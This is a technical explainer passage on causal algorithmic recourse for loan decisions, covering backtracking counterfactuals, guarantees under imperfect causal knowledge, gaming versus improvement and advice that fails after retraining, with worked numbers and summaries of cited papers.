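Infinitely many other backgrounds would also give an expenditure of 0.75, so backtracking needs a way to weigh them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a probability distribution they call the backtracking conditional. It gives the plausibility of each alternative background given the actual one, and is usually higher for backgrounds closer to the actual one. They combine it with the person's record, discard the backgrounds that don't fit the supposition, and compute the other variables from those that remain.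 The analyst has to choose this distribution, and different choices lead to different answers.

Some suppositions have no answer because no background conditions could make them true. For example, if a lender's system copies income into a second field, no background conditions can make the two fields differ. An intervention, however, can always set one of them to a new value.

### Which method answers which question

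Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend interventions for an applicant who wants to know what to do, since these account for the side effects of her actions. Backtracking can't reliably predict those effects, because it doesn't depend on which variable causes which. If two variables are always equal, the first might cause the second, the second might cause the first, or a shared latent variable might cause both. All three models give the same backtracking answers, but changing the first variable affects the second only in the first model.

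They consider backtracking promising for people who want to understand, diagnose or contest a decision, and who therefore ask which circumstances would most plausibly have led to approval. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (de Aguas and Jullum, 2026) divides the questions in the same way. Psychological experiments that von Kügelgen and colleagues review also fit this division. People tend to backtrack when asked what would have caused a hypothetical event, but most don't when asked about its effects.

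*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) looks for small changes to the latent variables. For the refused applicant, with α at 0.5, the smallest change that gets her approved raises U₁ by 0.2 and lowers her personal term by 0.4, giving an income of 1.2 and an expenditure of 0.2. She could be told that the lender would have approved someone who earned slightly more and had much thriftier habits.

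Fatemi and colleagues go further and recommend backtracking for advice too. Their method, BRACE, minimises

distance between x and x′ + λ × distance between the old and new latent variables

among profiles that the model approves. When λ is 0 this is the ordinary search for the nearest profile, which gives (1.25, 0.25) for squared distances. As λ grows, the answer moves towards (1.2, 0.2). BRACE avoids the search through every combination of interventions. Fatemi and colleagues also prove that, if each record fits only one set of latent values, one of the possible backtracking answers always matches the intervention. In the table above, this is the answer that changes only the personal term.

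Whether BRACE's answers are good advice depends on what the latent variables stand for. When an equation adds its latent variable, as the loan equations do, lowering the personal term by 0.4 has the same effect as an additive intervention that cuts spending by 0.4. So the applicant could follow the explanation by earning 0.2 more and cancelling 0.4 of her regular spending. But if a latent variable stands for her childhood or her health, the explanation may be true without identifying anything she can change.

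De Aguas and Jullum address part of this problem by letting the analyst choose which latent variables may differ. If the applicant's pay scale is fixed, the analyst can allow only her personal term to change. The explanation is then that she would have been approved if her habits had cost 0.5 less. Allowing too few variables to change can leave no explanation. For example, if α is 1 and only U₁ may change, no change to U₁ gets her approved.

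They tested this on census data, with a model that uses education, type of employer, weekly hours and occupation to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. For 200 people with an unfavourable prediction, they drew new values at random for the latent variable behind education and kept the other latent variables fixed. On average, 7.6% of the draws led to a favourable prediction, compared with 8.9% when every latent variable could change. When they required the new values to stay close to the old ones, these figures fell to 3.2% and 5.1%.

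In the successful random draws for education alone, people had more education 99.6% of the time, worked longer hours 76.6% of the time and had a different occupation 63.3% of the time. Hours and occupation changed because the fitted equations make them depend on education. A feature can therefore change even when its own latent variable is fixed. De Aguas and Jullum say that data on people as they are can't determine how close the alternative background should be to the real one, and suggest reporting the results for a range of choices.

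## What can be promised when the causal model is not fully known

The refused applicant, who earns 1 and spends 0.5, needs a raise of 1 if her expenditure rises by half of any raise. This answer depends on knowing the equation for expenditure and assuming that her personal term will stay the same until she reapplies. A real lender knows neither for certain. It has records of past applicants and perhaps an experiment or two, but some questions about her can't be answered from such data, however many people it covers.

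### Two models that fit the same data

Plečko gives two models that no amount of such data can distinguish. The original example is abstract, so suppose it describes a budgeting course. X is 1 for people who have taken the course and 0 for everyone else, and who takes it is random. W is income minus expenditure, so the lender approves anyone whose W is at least 1. U is a latent variable that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

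- Model A: W = X + U for everyone.
- Model B: W = X + U without the course, and W = X − U with it.

In model A, the course adds 1 to everybody's score. In model B, the course also reverses the sign of U, so the people who would score highest without the course would score lowest with it.

In both models, scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 without the course and one centred on 1 with it. The curve with the course is the same in both because a bell curve centred on 0 looks the same when flipped. An experiment that assigned the course at random would therefore produce the same two curves and the same average gain of 1 under either model. Nobody can both take the course and not take it, so the experiment can't show how the course changed any one person's score.

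The refused applicant hasn't taken the course and her score is 0.5, so her U is 0.5. If she takes the course, her score becomes 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 in model A, and the lender approves her. In model B, her score becomes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the lender refuses her again.

The models also disagree about how many people the course helps:

| Effect of the course on the decision | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
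| Approved either way | 15.9% | 0% |
| Approved only with the course | 34.1% | 50% |
| Approved only without the course | 0% | 15.9% |
| Refused either way | 50% | 34.1% |

In both columns, 15.9% of people get approved without the course and 50% with it, and records of the decisions can show only these rates.

Data can still limit the answer for a group. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives the tightest possible bounds on quantities such as the share of people approved only with the course. The formulas, as given in *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026), put that share between 34.1% and 50%, with models A and B at the two ends. Of the people refused without the course, between 41% and 59% would therefore be approved with it. If we also assume that the course never causes anyone to be refused, the range narrows to a single value,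 41%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that knowing part of the causal graph can also narrow such ranges.

Predicting the applicant's result requires an assumption about individuals. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation*, assume that people keep their rank. Her score of 0.5 is higher than 69% of scores without the course. If she keeps that rank among people who take it, her new score is 1.5, as in model A. In model B, she would drop to the 31st percentile. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) compares rank preservation to an assumption in epidemiology that rules out "defiers", people whom an exposure affects in the opposite direction from everyone else. Someone who knows the course well may find rank preservation reasonable, but the data fit model B as well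 as model A.

### When a guarantee is possible

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, use a similar pair of models to prove that if an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee it will work without knowing the true equations, whatever the amount or type of data. Knowing the causal graph isn't enough, because different equations can share a graph and fit the same data.

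The result has an exception for actions that affect no other feature. In the loan example, expenditure doesn't affect income, so the lender can guarantee the applicant approval if she spends 0.5 less and still earns 1. The lender can do this without knowing α, the amount by which expenditure rises when income rises by 1, but it can't guarantee the outcome of a raise.

For the remaining cases, Karimi and colleagues propose two methods that give a probability or an average instead. Both assume that the causal graph is known and that no hidden cause affects more than one feature.

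### Averaging over possible equations

The Gaussian-process method also assumes additive noise, meaning each feature is a function of its direct causes plus a latent term with a bell-curve distribution. The function can be any reasonably smooth curve. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over such curves, and fitting it to the records makes curves that pass near the data more likely.

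The method then carries out the usual three steps of abduction, action and prediction over the whole distribution of curves. This gives a range of possible results for one person. It recommends the cheapest action for which

average prediction ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation of the prediction

where 0.5 is the cut-off for approval and γ sets how cautious the advice is.

We can apply the same rule to the loan score, which has a cut-off of 1. Suppose we estimate from the records that α is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A raise of d then gives the applicant an average score of 0.5 + 0.5d, with a standard deviation of 0.1d. A raise of 1 brings the average exactly to the cut-off, so her chance of approval is about half. With γ at 2, she needs a raise of 1.67, which gives her about a 98% chance. She needs the extra 0.67 because α is not known exactly.

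Assuming additive noise rules out model B, because in model B the course changes the sign of the latent term instead of adding something to it. The method would therefore recommend the course to the applicant. It would have selected model A only because of the noise assumption, and no test on the lender's records could show that this selection was wrong.

### Averaging over similar people

The subgroup method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the action's average effect on people who share the person's values for the features the action can't affect. To do this, Karimi and colleagues train neural networks that generate plausible values for each feature given its direct causes.

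For a budgeting course, the method would give an approval rate of 50% among people who take it, which is correct in both models. For a raise, the method bases its estimate on everyone with the new income. It ignores the applicant's current expenditure because the raise would change that expenditure, but this discards the evidence that she is a fairly typical spender. In Plečko's version of the loan example, where personal terms have a standard deviation of 1, getting 90% of people approved requires an income of about 4.6, or a raise of 3.6.

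### How often the advice worked

Checking whether advice works requires the true equations, so Karimi and colleagues tested the methods on simulated people. Three of their simulations had three features each. A fourth had seven features, loosely modelled on German credit data, including income, savings and loan amount. They compared their methods with the simpler approach of fitting one set of equations and trusting it. These are the percentages of people for whom the recommended action succeeded, with logistic regression as the lender's model in the loan simulation:

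| Method | Straight-line equations | Curved equations, additive noise | Non-additive noise | Loan simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fitted straight-line model | 100% | 54% | 98% | 19% |
| One fitted curved model | 90% | 91% | 70% | 41% |
| Gaussian-process method | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Subgroup method | 89% | 98% | 100% | 94% |

Relying on one fitted causal model was risky, and how risky depended on the lender's model. In the loan simulation, recommendations based on the linear causal equations worked for 19% of people when the lender used logistic regression, 80% when it used a small neural network, and 94% when it used a random forest.

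The Gaussian-process method did well even where its assumption of additive noise was false. But *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) also reports results from a coarser search, where the Gaussian-process method succeeded 88% of the time with non-additive noise, compared with 94% for the subgroup method. None of the simulations was designed to be as unfavorable as model B.

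Because both methods are cautious, they recommended larger changes than the true equations did. In the loan simulation, the changes were about 14% larger with the Gaussian-process method and 50% larger with the subgroup method. Better estimates can't make the subgroup method fully reliable. When Karimi and colleagues gave it the true averages in the straight-line simulation, its advice still failed for 10% of people, because an action that works for a group on average may not work for every member.

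### Hidden causes and uncertain graphs

People in expensive cities may both earn more and spend more, so part of the link between income and expenditure may come from the city. If the lender doesn't record where applicants live, both of these methods can misjudge the effect of a raise.

von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects*, allow for hidden causes of this kind. Their method requires a known graph and features with a limited number of possible values. It lists every way in which a feature could respond to its causes, much like the four rows of the table for the budgeting course. It then searches all mixtures of these responses that fit the data for the ones that give the lowest and highest average predictions for someone with the person's record. If even the lowest average is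 above the cut-off, the action works on average, though not necessarily for that person. The researchers suggest using the worst possible result instead of the average if someone wants a stricter promise.

The causal graph may also be uncertain. A lender's records may show that people with more savings have less debt, without showing whether saving reduces debt or debt prevents saving. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott et al., 2026) fits Gaussian processes to every graph compatible with the data and looks for one action that works under all of them. In its mortgage example, the least demanding action under each graph fails under the other. Setting both savings and debt is slightly more demanding but works either way, because the direction of the link between them no longer matters.

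Sometimes no such action exists. Suppose an applicant can change only her savings and the lender looks only at debt. If debt affects savings and not the other way round, nothing she does will help, so no action works under every graph. Li and colleagues therefore also tried requiring success under only 80% of the graphs. They simulated 1,000 refused people with 20 features linked in a chain, which gave 20 possible graphs:

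| Requirement | People offered an action | Actions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Must work under all 20 graphs | 341 | 251 |
| Must work under at least 16 | 436 | 184 |

Under the looser requirement, more people got advice but it helped fewer of them, because the true graph could be one of the four under which the action fails. All 436 actions recommended under this requirement passed a fresh check against the fitted models, so a lender without the true equations would have had no warning that some would fail.

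What people could change affected the results more than the number of possible graphs did. In a simulated loan problem with four possible graphs, the strict version found an action for 93.7% of people when they could change their savings directly, and for 20.0% when they couldn't. Some methods avoid this difficulty by assuming the causal model is known. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, a recent example, leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work.

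### When circumstances change before the second decision

Even a lender who knows the true equations may be unable to promise much, because the applicant's latent variables can change before she reapplies. Plečko, Collin Wang and Elias Bareinboim divide these variables into a fixed part, such as ability, and a variable part, such as recent stress. The fixed part stays the same for the second decision, while the variable part is redrawn at random.

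Their main example is a student who fails an exam and can retake it two weeks later. The score is

T = X + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

where X is 1 for students who attend office hours and 0 for others. A score of at least 1 is a pass. Ability, stress and sleep are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The student didn't attend office hours and scored 0. Suppose that, unknown to the examiners, the student's ability was 1, stress was 1 and sleep was −1, which gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. If the student now attended office hours and nothing else changed, the new score would be 1, a certain pass. But stress and sleep will be different on the day of the next exam.

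Given the student's ability, the predicted score is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, minus the new stress and plus the new sleep. Those two terms have a combined variance of 2, so the chance of scoring at least 1 is Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The paper gives 0.76 because it leaves out the 2 in front of ability at this step, which makes the average score 2 instead of 3.

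The examiners know only the old score. The latent terms in it sum to 0. This sum has a variance of 6, of which 4 comes from ability and carries over to the new score. Given the old sum of 0, the new sum has a mean of 4/6 × 0 = 0 and a variance of 6 − 4²/6 = 10/3. Office hours add 1, so the new score is as likely to be above 1 as below it, and the student's chance of passing is 1/2.

The same formulas cover other cases:

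| What we know about the student | Plan | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Ability is 1 | Attend office hours | 92% |
| Old score was 0 | Attend office hours | 50% |
| Old score was 0 | Just retake the exam | 29% |
| Old score was −2 | Attend office hours | 23% |

If all students attended office hours, half would pass. That average happens to match the chance of passing for a student who scored 0, but it is far too high for one who scored −2.

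### Post-recourse stability

To predict the second decision from records of first decisions, we need to know how the variable part gets redrawn. Plečko's condition for this, post-recourse stability, has two parts:

1. The latent variables stay the same for every feature that the action doesn't affect.
2. For features that it does affect, the fixed part stays the same and the variable part comes from the same distribution as before.

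The second part fails if students find retakes more stressful. In one version of the example, average stress rises by 1 and average sleep falls by 1 before the retake. The student who scored 0 then has about a 14% chance of passing after office hours, instead of 50%. The second part can also fail in the other direction, if people do better on a test because they have taken it before.

When the condition holds, the lender's archive shows how expenditure varies among people with any given income, and it will vary in the same way among people who have just got a raise to that income. The archive doesn't show where a particular applicant will be in that distribution. If she now spends less than 80% of people with her income do, that may not be true after the raise.

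Plečko's method fills this gap with a copula, a formula that links two percentiles. For each feature that the action affects, it works as follows:

1. Learn from the archive how the feature varies given its direct causes.
2. Find the person's current percentile.
3. Draw many possible new percentiles from the copula.
4. Convert each one into a value, using the person's new circumstances.

The lender then runs its model on the results and counts how many lead to approval. A number τ controls how closely the old and new percentiles agree. They are identical at τ = 1, unrelated at τ = 0, and reversed at τ = −1. Models A and B for the budgeting course therefore correspond to τ = 1 and τ = −1, respectively.

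The archive contains no information about τ, so Plečko suggests trying several values. We can do something similar for the loan, using an ordinary correlation between the applicant's old and new personal terms instead of τ. With α at 0.5, these are the raises she needs:

| Correlation | Raise for a 90% chance of approval |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 3.6 |

If her personal term stayed the same, a raise of 1 would be enough. If the correlation is 0, her old expenditure is not evidence about her new personal term, so she needs the same raise as in the subgroup method.

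Plečko ran the copula method on records of 10,459 people who had applied for home-equity credit. The action raised the share of a person's accounts that had never been overdue to 85% and cut their credit card balances to 20% of the limit. As τ fell from 1 to 0.7, the predictions for the same person spread out, so the chance of approval depended on τ. Nobody in the data had taken the action, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test its accuracy.

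### Learning from people who tried

A lender that gives advice will eventually see some of the same people again. It can then pair each person's records from before and after the action, which Plečko calls recourse data. With enough pairs, the lender can estimate τ instead of guessing it, and check whether the copula fits.

These records could distinguish the two models of the budgeting course. If people's latent variables hardly change, those who scored 0.5 will return with scores near 1.5 in model A and near 0.5 in model B. An ordinary experiment can't distinguish the models, because it measures each person either with the course or without it.

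Since real pairs weren't available, Plečko simulated them from equations fitted to the home-equity data. In one version, the copula was correct, with τ at 2/3. In another, everyone's percentile rose between applications, which violates post-recourse stability. With 5,000 ordinary records and 500 pairs, the check raised false alarms at about the expected rate when the copula was correct, and it usually detected an incorrect one.

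When the check fails, the lender can drop the copula and predict each new value directly from the person's old value, old circumstances and new circumstances. This requires many more pairs. In the version where everyone's percentile rose, Plečko compared three sets of predictions with the true values for 50 people. The direct method was the most accurate, followed by ignoring people's old values and then by relying on the copula.

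A theorem for linear equations explains why old values help. If the old and new latent terms have correlation ρ, using the old term reduces the variance of the prediction error by a fraction ρ², given enough data. A correlation of 0.8 reduces it by 64%.

Recourse data come only from people who were refused and then acted. The methods can correct for this if the decision to act depends only on recorded features. If the most determined people act, and the lender doesn't record determination, its predictions will be too optimistic for everyone else.

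### Which promise fits which knowledge

Each of these promises assumes that the lender still uses the same model when the applicant returns:

| What the lender knows | What it can promise her | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| The action affects no other feature, and those features will stay the same | A guarantee | Spending 0.5 less is enough |
| The exact equations, and her latent variables will stay the same | A guarantee | A raise of 1 is enough |
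| The graph, and her latent terms are additive and will stay the same | A probability for her | A raise of 1.67 gives her a 98% chance |
| The graph, and how closely old and new latent terms agree | A probability for her that allows for changed circumstances | A raise of 2.1 gives her a 90% chance if the correlation is 0.9 |
| Only the graph | An average for people like her | Half of people who earn 2 get approved |
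| The graph, but hidden causes may exist | A range for that average | Depends on the data |

Karimi and colleagues recommend individual predictions when the latent variables mostly describe the person, and group averages when these variables include circumstances that may change between applications. A lender can combine the two by treating spending habits as fixed and the local job market as changeable.

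Some statisticians would avoid the individual predictions altogether. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) reject proposals by Judea Pearl and others to choose medical treatments partly by what would have happened to the same patient under the treatment not given. They call this approach "dangerously misguided" because nobody can observe that outcome, and they prefer standard statistical decision theory.

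The budgeting course example supports their objection. If a lender told the applicant what the course would have done for her last year, it would be choosing between models A and B without evidence. The objection is weaker against a forecast of her next application, because if she takes the course and reapplies, the lender will see her new score and can check how accurate its forecasts are.

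## Changing the prediction versus changing the outcome

Every promise so far has been about approval, but the lender and the applicant also need the loan to be repaid. If the applicant defaults, she has a debt she can't repay and the lender loses money. An action can get her approved without making her any more likely to repay.

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. Suppose people with careful money habits tend to repay their loans and to have several cards. A model trained on past records will then raise a person's score slightly for each card. Someone who opens three accounts gets a higher score, but her habits and her chance of repaying stay the same.

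A feature can help to predict an outcome for several reasons:

| Relation to the outcome | Example | What changing it directly does |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Income helps people repay | Improves the prediction and the outcome |
| Effect | Skilled programmers publish more code on the website GitHub | Improves only the prediction |
| Correlate | Careful habits lead to repayment and to more cards | Improves only the prediction |

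A model trained only for accuracy will use all three, since each carries information about the outcome. Researchers call an action "gaming" if it changes the prediction without improving the outcome, and "improvement" if it improves the outcome.

### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

People who know how a lender decides have a reason to change their features in response. Strategic classification studies how to train models when people do this. According to *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), the field's standard assumption is that changing features doesn't change true outcomes, and so can't improve them.

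Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, include both gaming and improvement in one causal model. A person with features x chooses the action a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where f is the decision rule and c is the cost of the action to that person. If the average outcome is better after people respond than it was before, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise, Miller and colleagues count it as encouraging gaming. It can be hard to guess which of these a rule will do. For example, they cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not make them more productive, plausible as that sounds.

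A rule can sometimes encourage improvement even if it uses no causes of the outcome. Suppose an employer looks only at how much code applicants have published, which is an effect of their skill. If skilled people find publishing much easier, the easiest way to publish more may be to study first. Miller and colleagues give a formula for cases like this. For example, if raising the effect by 1 on its own takes 0.625 units of effort, but raising the cause by 0.5 as well brings the total down to 0.5, people will do both. The average outcome then rises by 0.5 even though the rule ignores the cause.

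Their main theorem is that anyone with a reliable method for designing rules that encourage improvement could also use it to find out which variables cause which. The lender's records, for example, link savings and debt without showing which affects the other. We could use the method to look for a rule that reduces people's debt when savings are the only thing they can realistically change. If savings affect debt, such a rule exists. If debt affects savings instead, changing savings does nothing to debt, so the method will report failure. Either result shows which variable affects the other, and repeating the test for each link gives the direction of every arrow in the graph.

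Records alone generally aren't enough to determine these directions, so the method needs causal knowledge from another source, such as an experiment. The theorem assumes that, for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect. It doesn't rule out that a lender could find a good rule by luck or common sense. Few people doubt, for example, that income helps with repayment.

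*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects that it is sometimes meaningless to call an observable feature causal or non-causal, because people change it by acting on something unobserved. A loan applicant's bank balance could rise because she spends less or because a friend lends her money for a week. The balance looks the same either way, but only spending less makes her more likely to repay, so it makes more sense to classify the action than the feature.

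### Advice that aims at the outcome

A lender could discourage gaming by relying less on features that people can fake, but these may be among its best predictors. In the Twitter experiment, a bot detector that ignored every changeable feature was only slightly better than guessing. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, change the advice instead. They look for the action that solves

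min over a: cost(a, x), subject to P(Y = 1 after a, given x) ≥ γ

Here Y = 1 means a good outcome, such as repayment, and γ is the required probability of that outcome. Earlier causal methods used approval instead of Y. As in the previous section, one version uses the full equations to predict what will happen to the individual, and another uses only the causal graph to predict an average for similar people.

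The requirement concerns only the outcome, but it also implies a minimum chance of approval. Suppose the lender's model outputs an accurate probability of repayment, and the lender approves anyone above 0.5. If an action gives people a 95% chance of repaying, their predicted probabilities average 0.95. Approved people can have at most 1 and refused people at most 0.5, so if η is the share approved,

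0.95 ≤ η × 1 + (1 − η) × 0.5

and η must be at least 0.9. For any cut-off t, the chance of approval is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). If γ is only 0.75, this guarantees approval for just half of people.

The guarantee requires the model to stay accurate after people act. For the group version, König and colleagues prove that the best possible model stays accurate if people act only on causes of the outcome, no hidden cause affects several variables, and the training data include people who resemble them after they have acted. For the individual version, the lender needs a model that also uses the person's old record.

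They tested the method on four simulated problems, against the nearest approved profile and ordinary causal recourse. In one problem, the model predicts whether programmers are at a senior level. In another, it predicts whether hospital visitors are free of Covid. These are the results for the individual versions with a target of 95%:

| Problem | Type of advice | Outcome improved | Accepted | Accepted by a refitted model | Effort |
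|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Nearest profile | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.3 |
| Programming | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.1 |
| Programming | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.2 |
| Covid | Nearest profile | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.6 |
| Covid | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.5 |
| Covid | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 2.0 |

The two older methods recommended only changes to programmers' GitHub profiles, such as adding commits (saved changes to code). Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or gaining experience, which took about 100 times as much effort as ordinary causal recourse. That ratio depends on the formula for effort, in which one step up in education counts as much as 50,000 commits.

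In a problem where every feature was a cause of the outcome, gaming was impossible, but the older methods still improved the outcome for fewer than half of people. They recommend changes that move people only to the decision boundary, where the chance of a good outcome is about 50%.

Improvement-focused advice is of little use to someone who wants to challenge a decision. If a model rates visitors as high-risk because of a spurious link with their country of origin, telling them to get vaccinated hides the problem. König and colleagues recommend also showing people explanations of what the model relied on.

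### When the lender retrains on the results

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation system that sends everyone leaving a concert down the same quick road, which then becomes congested. Performative prediction is the study of models whose use changes the data they later receive. In lending, applicants respond to the model, the lender retrains it on the new records, and applicants respond again.

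A model is stable if retraining it on the data its use produces gives the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have lower error after people had responded to that other model. In general, neither property implies the other.

To see how the cycle can settle, suppose a lender predicts repayment by multiplying a person's number of card accounts by a weight w. Measure accounts and repayment relative to their original averages, with accounts in standard deviations, and let the best weight at the start be 0.5. Everyone responds by opening s × w dummy accounts, which have no effect on repayment. Retraining by least squares then gives

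new w = 0.5 / (1 + s²w²)

| Strength of response | Weight in successive rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.43, 0.42 | Settles at 0.42 |
| s = 10 | 0.50, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02 | Keeps alternating |

When applicants respond strongly by opening dummy accounts, the feature becomes almost useless, so the lender nearly drops it. People then stop opening the accounts, the feature becomes informative again, and the lender restores it.

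In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala and colleagues study this cycle for linear models with many features. An action on one feature spreads along the arrows of a causal graph to other features and to the outcome, and they add up its effects along every path. The recommended action maximises the gain in predicted score minus cost/κ, where a larger κ means a stronger response. They prove that repeated retraining approaches a stable model, given enough data, if

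κ < m / (L × Λ)

Here m measures how sharply the training error rises as the weights move away from their best values, and L measures how sensitive the training problem is to changes in the weights or the data. Λ is larger when actions are easier to take or their effects spread further through the graph.

They tested this on a simulated loan problem with seven features and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. On the Taiwan data, retraining converged within a few rounds at every response strength κ they tried. On the simulated data, it converged when responses were weaker, but not when κ was 5, 10 or 15. The formula guarantees convergence only for κ below about 0.00000001, which is far too low to help a lender find the real limit.

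The stable models had lower error than models that ignored people's responses, and the gap grew as the responses became stronger. The graph also mattered, because savings in the simulation and credit limits in the Taiwan data changed substantially when people acted on the variables that cause them, even when nobody could act on them directly.

The Taiwan results are weaker evidence about real lending than they may appear. The repayment scores came from a logistic regression, not from observing clients who had followed advice. The recommended action also doesn't depend on a person's features, so everyone's features shift by the same amount, as in the example with card accounts. A lender could offset such a shift by adding a constant to its formula, but these models have no constant term. Real people would respond differently from one another, which a constant could not correct for.

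### Advice that undermines itself

Even if the lender's model eventually settles, an applicant may have followed advice based on an earlier version. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) ask in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* whether advice still works after the lender has retrained the model on data from people who followed it. In their example, a company tells rejected software engineers to make more commits on GitHub. Some tools generate daily commits automatically. If many applicants use them, GitHub activity will no longer indicate skill, and the retrained model may no longer use it.

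The 2022 paper by König and colleagues gives an invented Covid example in which a hospital's model admits anyone without symptoms. The easiest way for a rejected visitor to get in is to suppress the symptoms with cough drops. Among people who follow this advice, the model's accuracy falls from about 95% to about 5%. After retraining on equal numbers of records from before and after the advice, the model rejects everyone who is unvaccinated, with or without symptoms. The cough drops then work only for people who were already vaccinated.

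The 2025 paper proves that, if there are no hidden common causes, advice can invalidate itself only if it involves changing an effect of the outcome, or if the decision or the advice depends on such an effect. Because of the second condition, even advice to change a cause can fail.

Suppose half of a company's applicants have a degree, and everyone has a hidden level of autonomy spread evenly between 0 and 1. Graduates are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and non-graduates if it is above 0.55. All graduates are active on GitHub, but non-graduates are active only if they are qualified. The company accepts any group in which at least half are qualified. It therefore accepts all graduates, 55% of whom are qualified, and rejects the inactive non-graduates.

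The company advises the people it rejected to get a degree. A degree qualifies only the 18% of them whose autonomy is between 0.45 and 0.55, but everyone who follows the advice then has a record that looks like any other graduate's. If these new graduates make up a fifth of the new training records, the share of graduates who are qualified falls to 43%. The retrained model then rejects every graduate, including those who had a degree before the company gave its advice.

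König and colleagues prove that advice to change only causes stays valid under further conditions. One is that the hidden factors behind the outcome and its effects are drawn again before the second decision, like the student's stress in the previous section. Another is that these factors stay the same and enter the equations in a simple way, such as by addition.

König and colleagues ran experiments on five kinds of simulated equations and a model of first-year college grades fitted to real data. In the college data, retraining cut the acceptance rate by nearly 80% among people who followed the nearest-profile or ordinary causal advice. Retraining made no difference in any setting for people who followed the improvement-focused advice. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so both standard methods recommended changing effects. The drop would presumably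 be smaller where causes are easier to change.

### Other reasons advice can stop working

Lenders also retrain their models for reasons unrelated to advice, such as new data or routine maintenance. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for keeping advice valid. A common measure is validity after retraining, the percentage of recommendations that still work under the updated model.

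Refitting a model, even to the same data, can invalidate advice. In 2022 experiments by König and colleagues on four problems, refitted models rejected 40%, 33% and 24% of people who had moved to the nearest approved profile in three of the problems, and nobody in the Covid problem. With a 95% target, the individual version of improvement-focused advice failed for at most 5% of people in any problem, and the group version for at most 10%.

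One way to make advice more robust is to recommend an action that would still work after the worst plausible change to the model. Suppose retraining could change each weight in the loan rule by up to 0.1. In the worst case, the score becomes 0.9 × income − 1.1 × expenditure. If the applicant's expenditure stays at 0.5, she needs a raise of 0.72 instead of 0.5, or 44% more. If her expenditure rises by half of any raise, she needs a raise of 1.86 instead of 1, or 86% more.

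The extra effort depends on how the lender limits possible changes to the model. If the two weights can change by at most 0.1 in total, the worst case is a drop in the income weight to 0.9, and a raise of 0.67 is enough if expenditure stays at 0.5. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (2025) confirms that making advice robust can substantially increase the effort it requires. Its algorithm, which finds the best robust advice for a class of linear models, sometimes reduced that effort by several orders of magnitude compared with limiting each weight separately.

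Robust advice can also leave people with fewer options. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) show in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that it pushes people towards profiles where past favourable outcomes greatly outnumber unfavourable ones. These profiles tend to reflect the behaviour of the majority, so the burden falls disproportionately on underrepresented groups. The paper supports this with a theoretical argument and experiments on 39 datasets.

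An applicant may also fail to follow the advice exactly. If the lender tells her to earn 1.5 and she reaches only 1.45, her score is 0.95 and the lender refuses her again. To allow for a shortfall of up to 0.1, the lender would have to recommend an income of 1.6. Jiang and colleagues list nine methods that deal with imprecise execution and 18 that deal with model changes.

Finally, acting takes time, and circumstances can change in the meantime. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. Suppose the applicant's pay rises by 0.05 a month, so she expects to reach an income of 1.5 in ten months. If rising rents add 0.02 a month to her expenditure, she will score only 0.8 by then, even though the lender's rule hasn't changed and she has followed the lender's advice exactly. She will need about 17 months to get approved.

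### How advice can lower the lender's accuracy

Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) prove in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that if a lender's model is as accurate as possible before anyone receives advice, giving advice makes it less accurate. This holds even if following the advice really improves people's chances of repaying.

Suppose 100 refused applicants each have a 20% chance of repaying, and all of them follow advice that takes them to the decision boundary, where people normally have a 50% chance. Fokkema and colleagues distinguish a defiant case, in which people's chances of repaying stay the same, from a compliant case, in which their chances match their new features. They avoid the word "gaming" because people may follow useless advice in good faith. The last row of the table adds advice with a 95% improvement target:

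| Situation | Would repay | Decision | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 20 | Refuse all 100 | 20 |
| Advice, defiant case | 20 | Approve all 100 | 80 |
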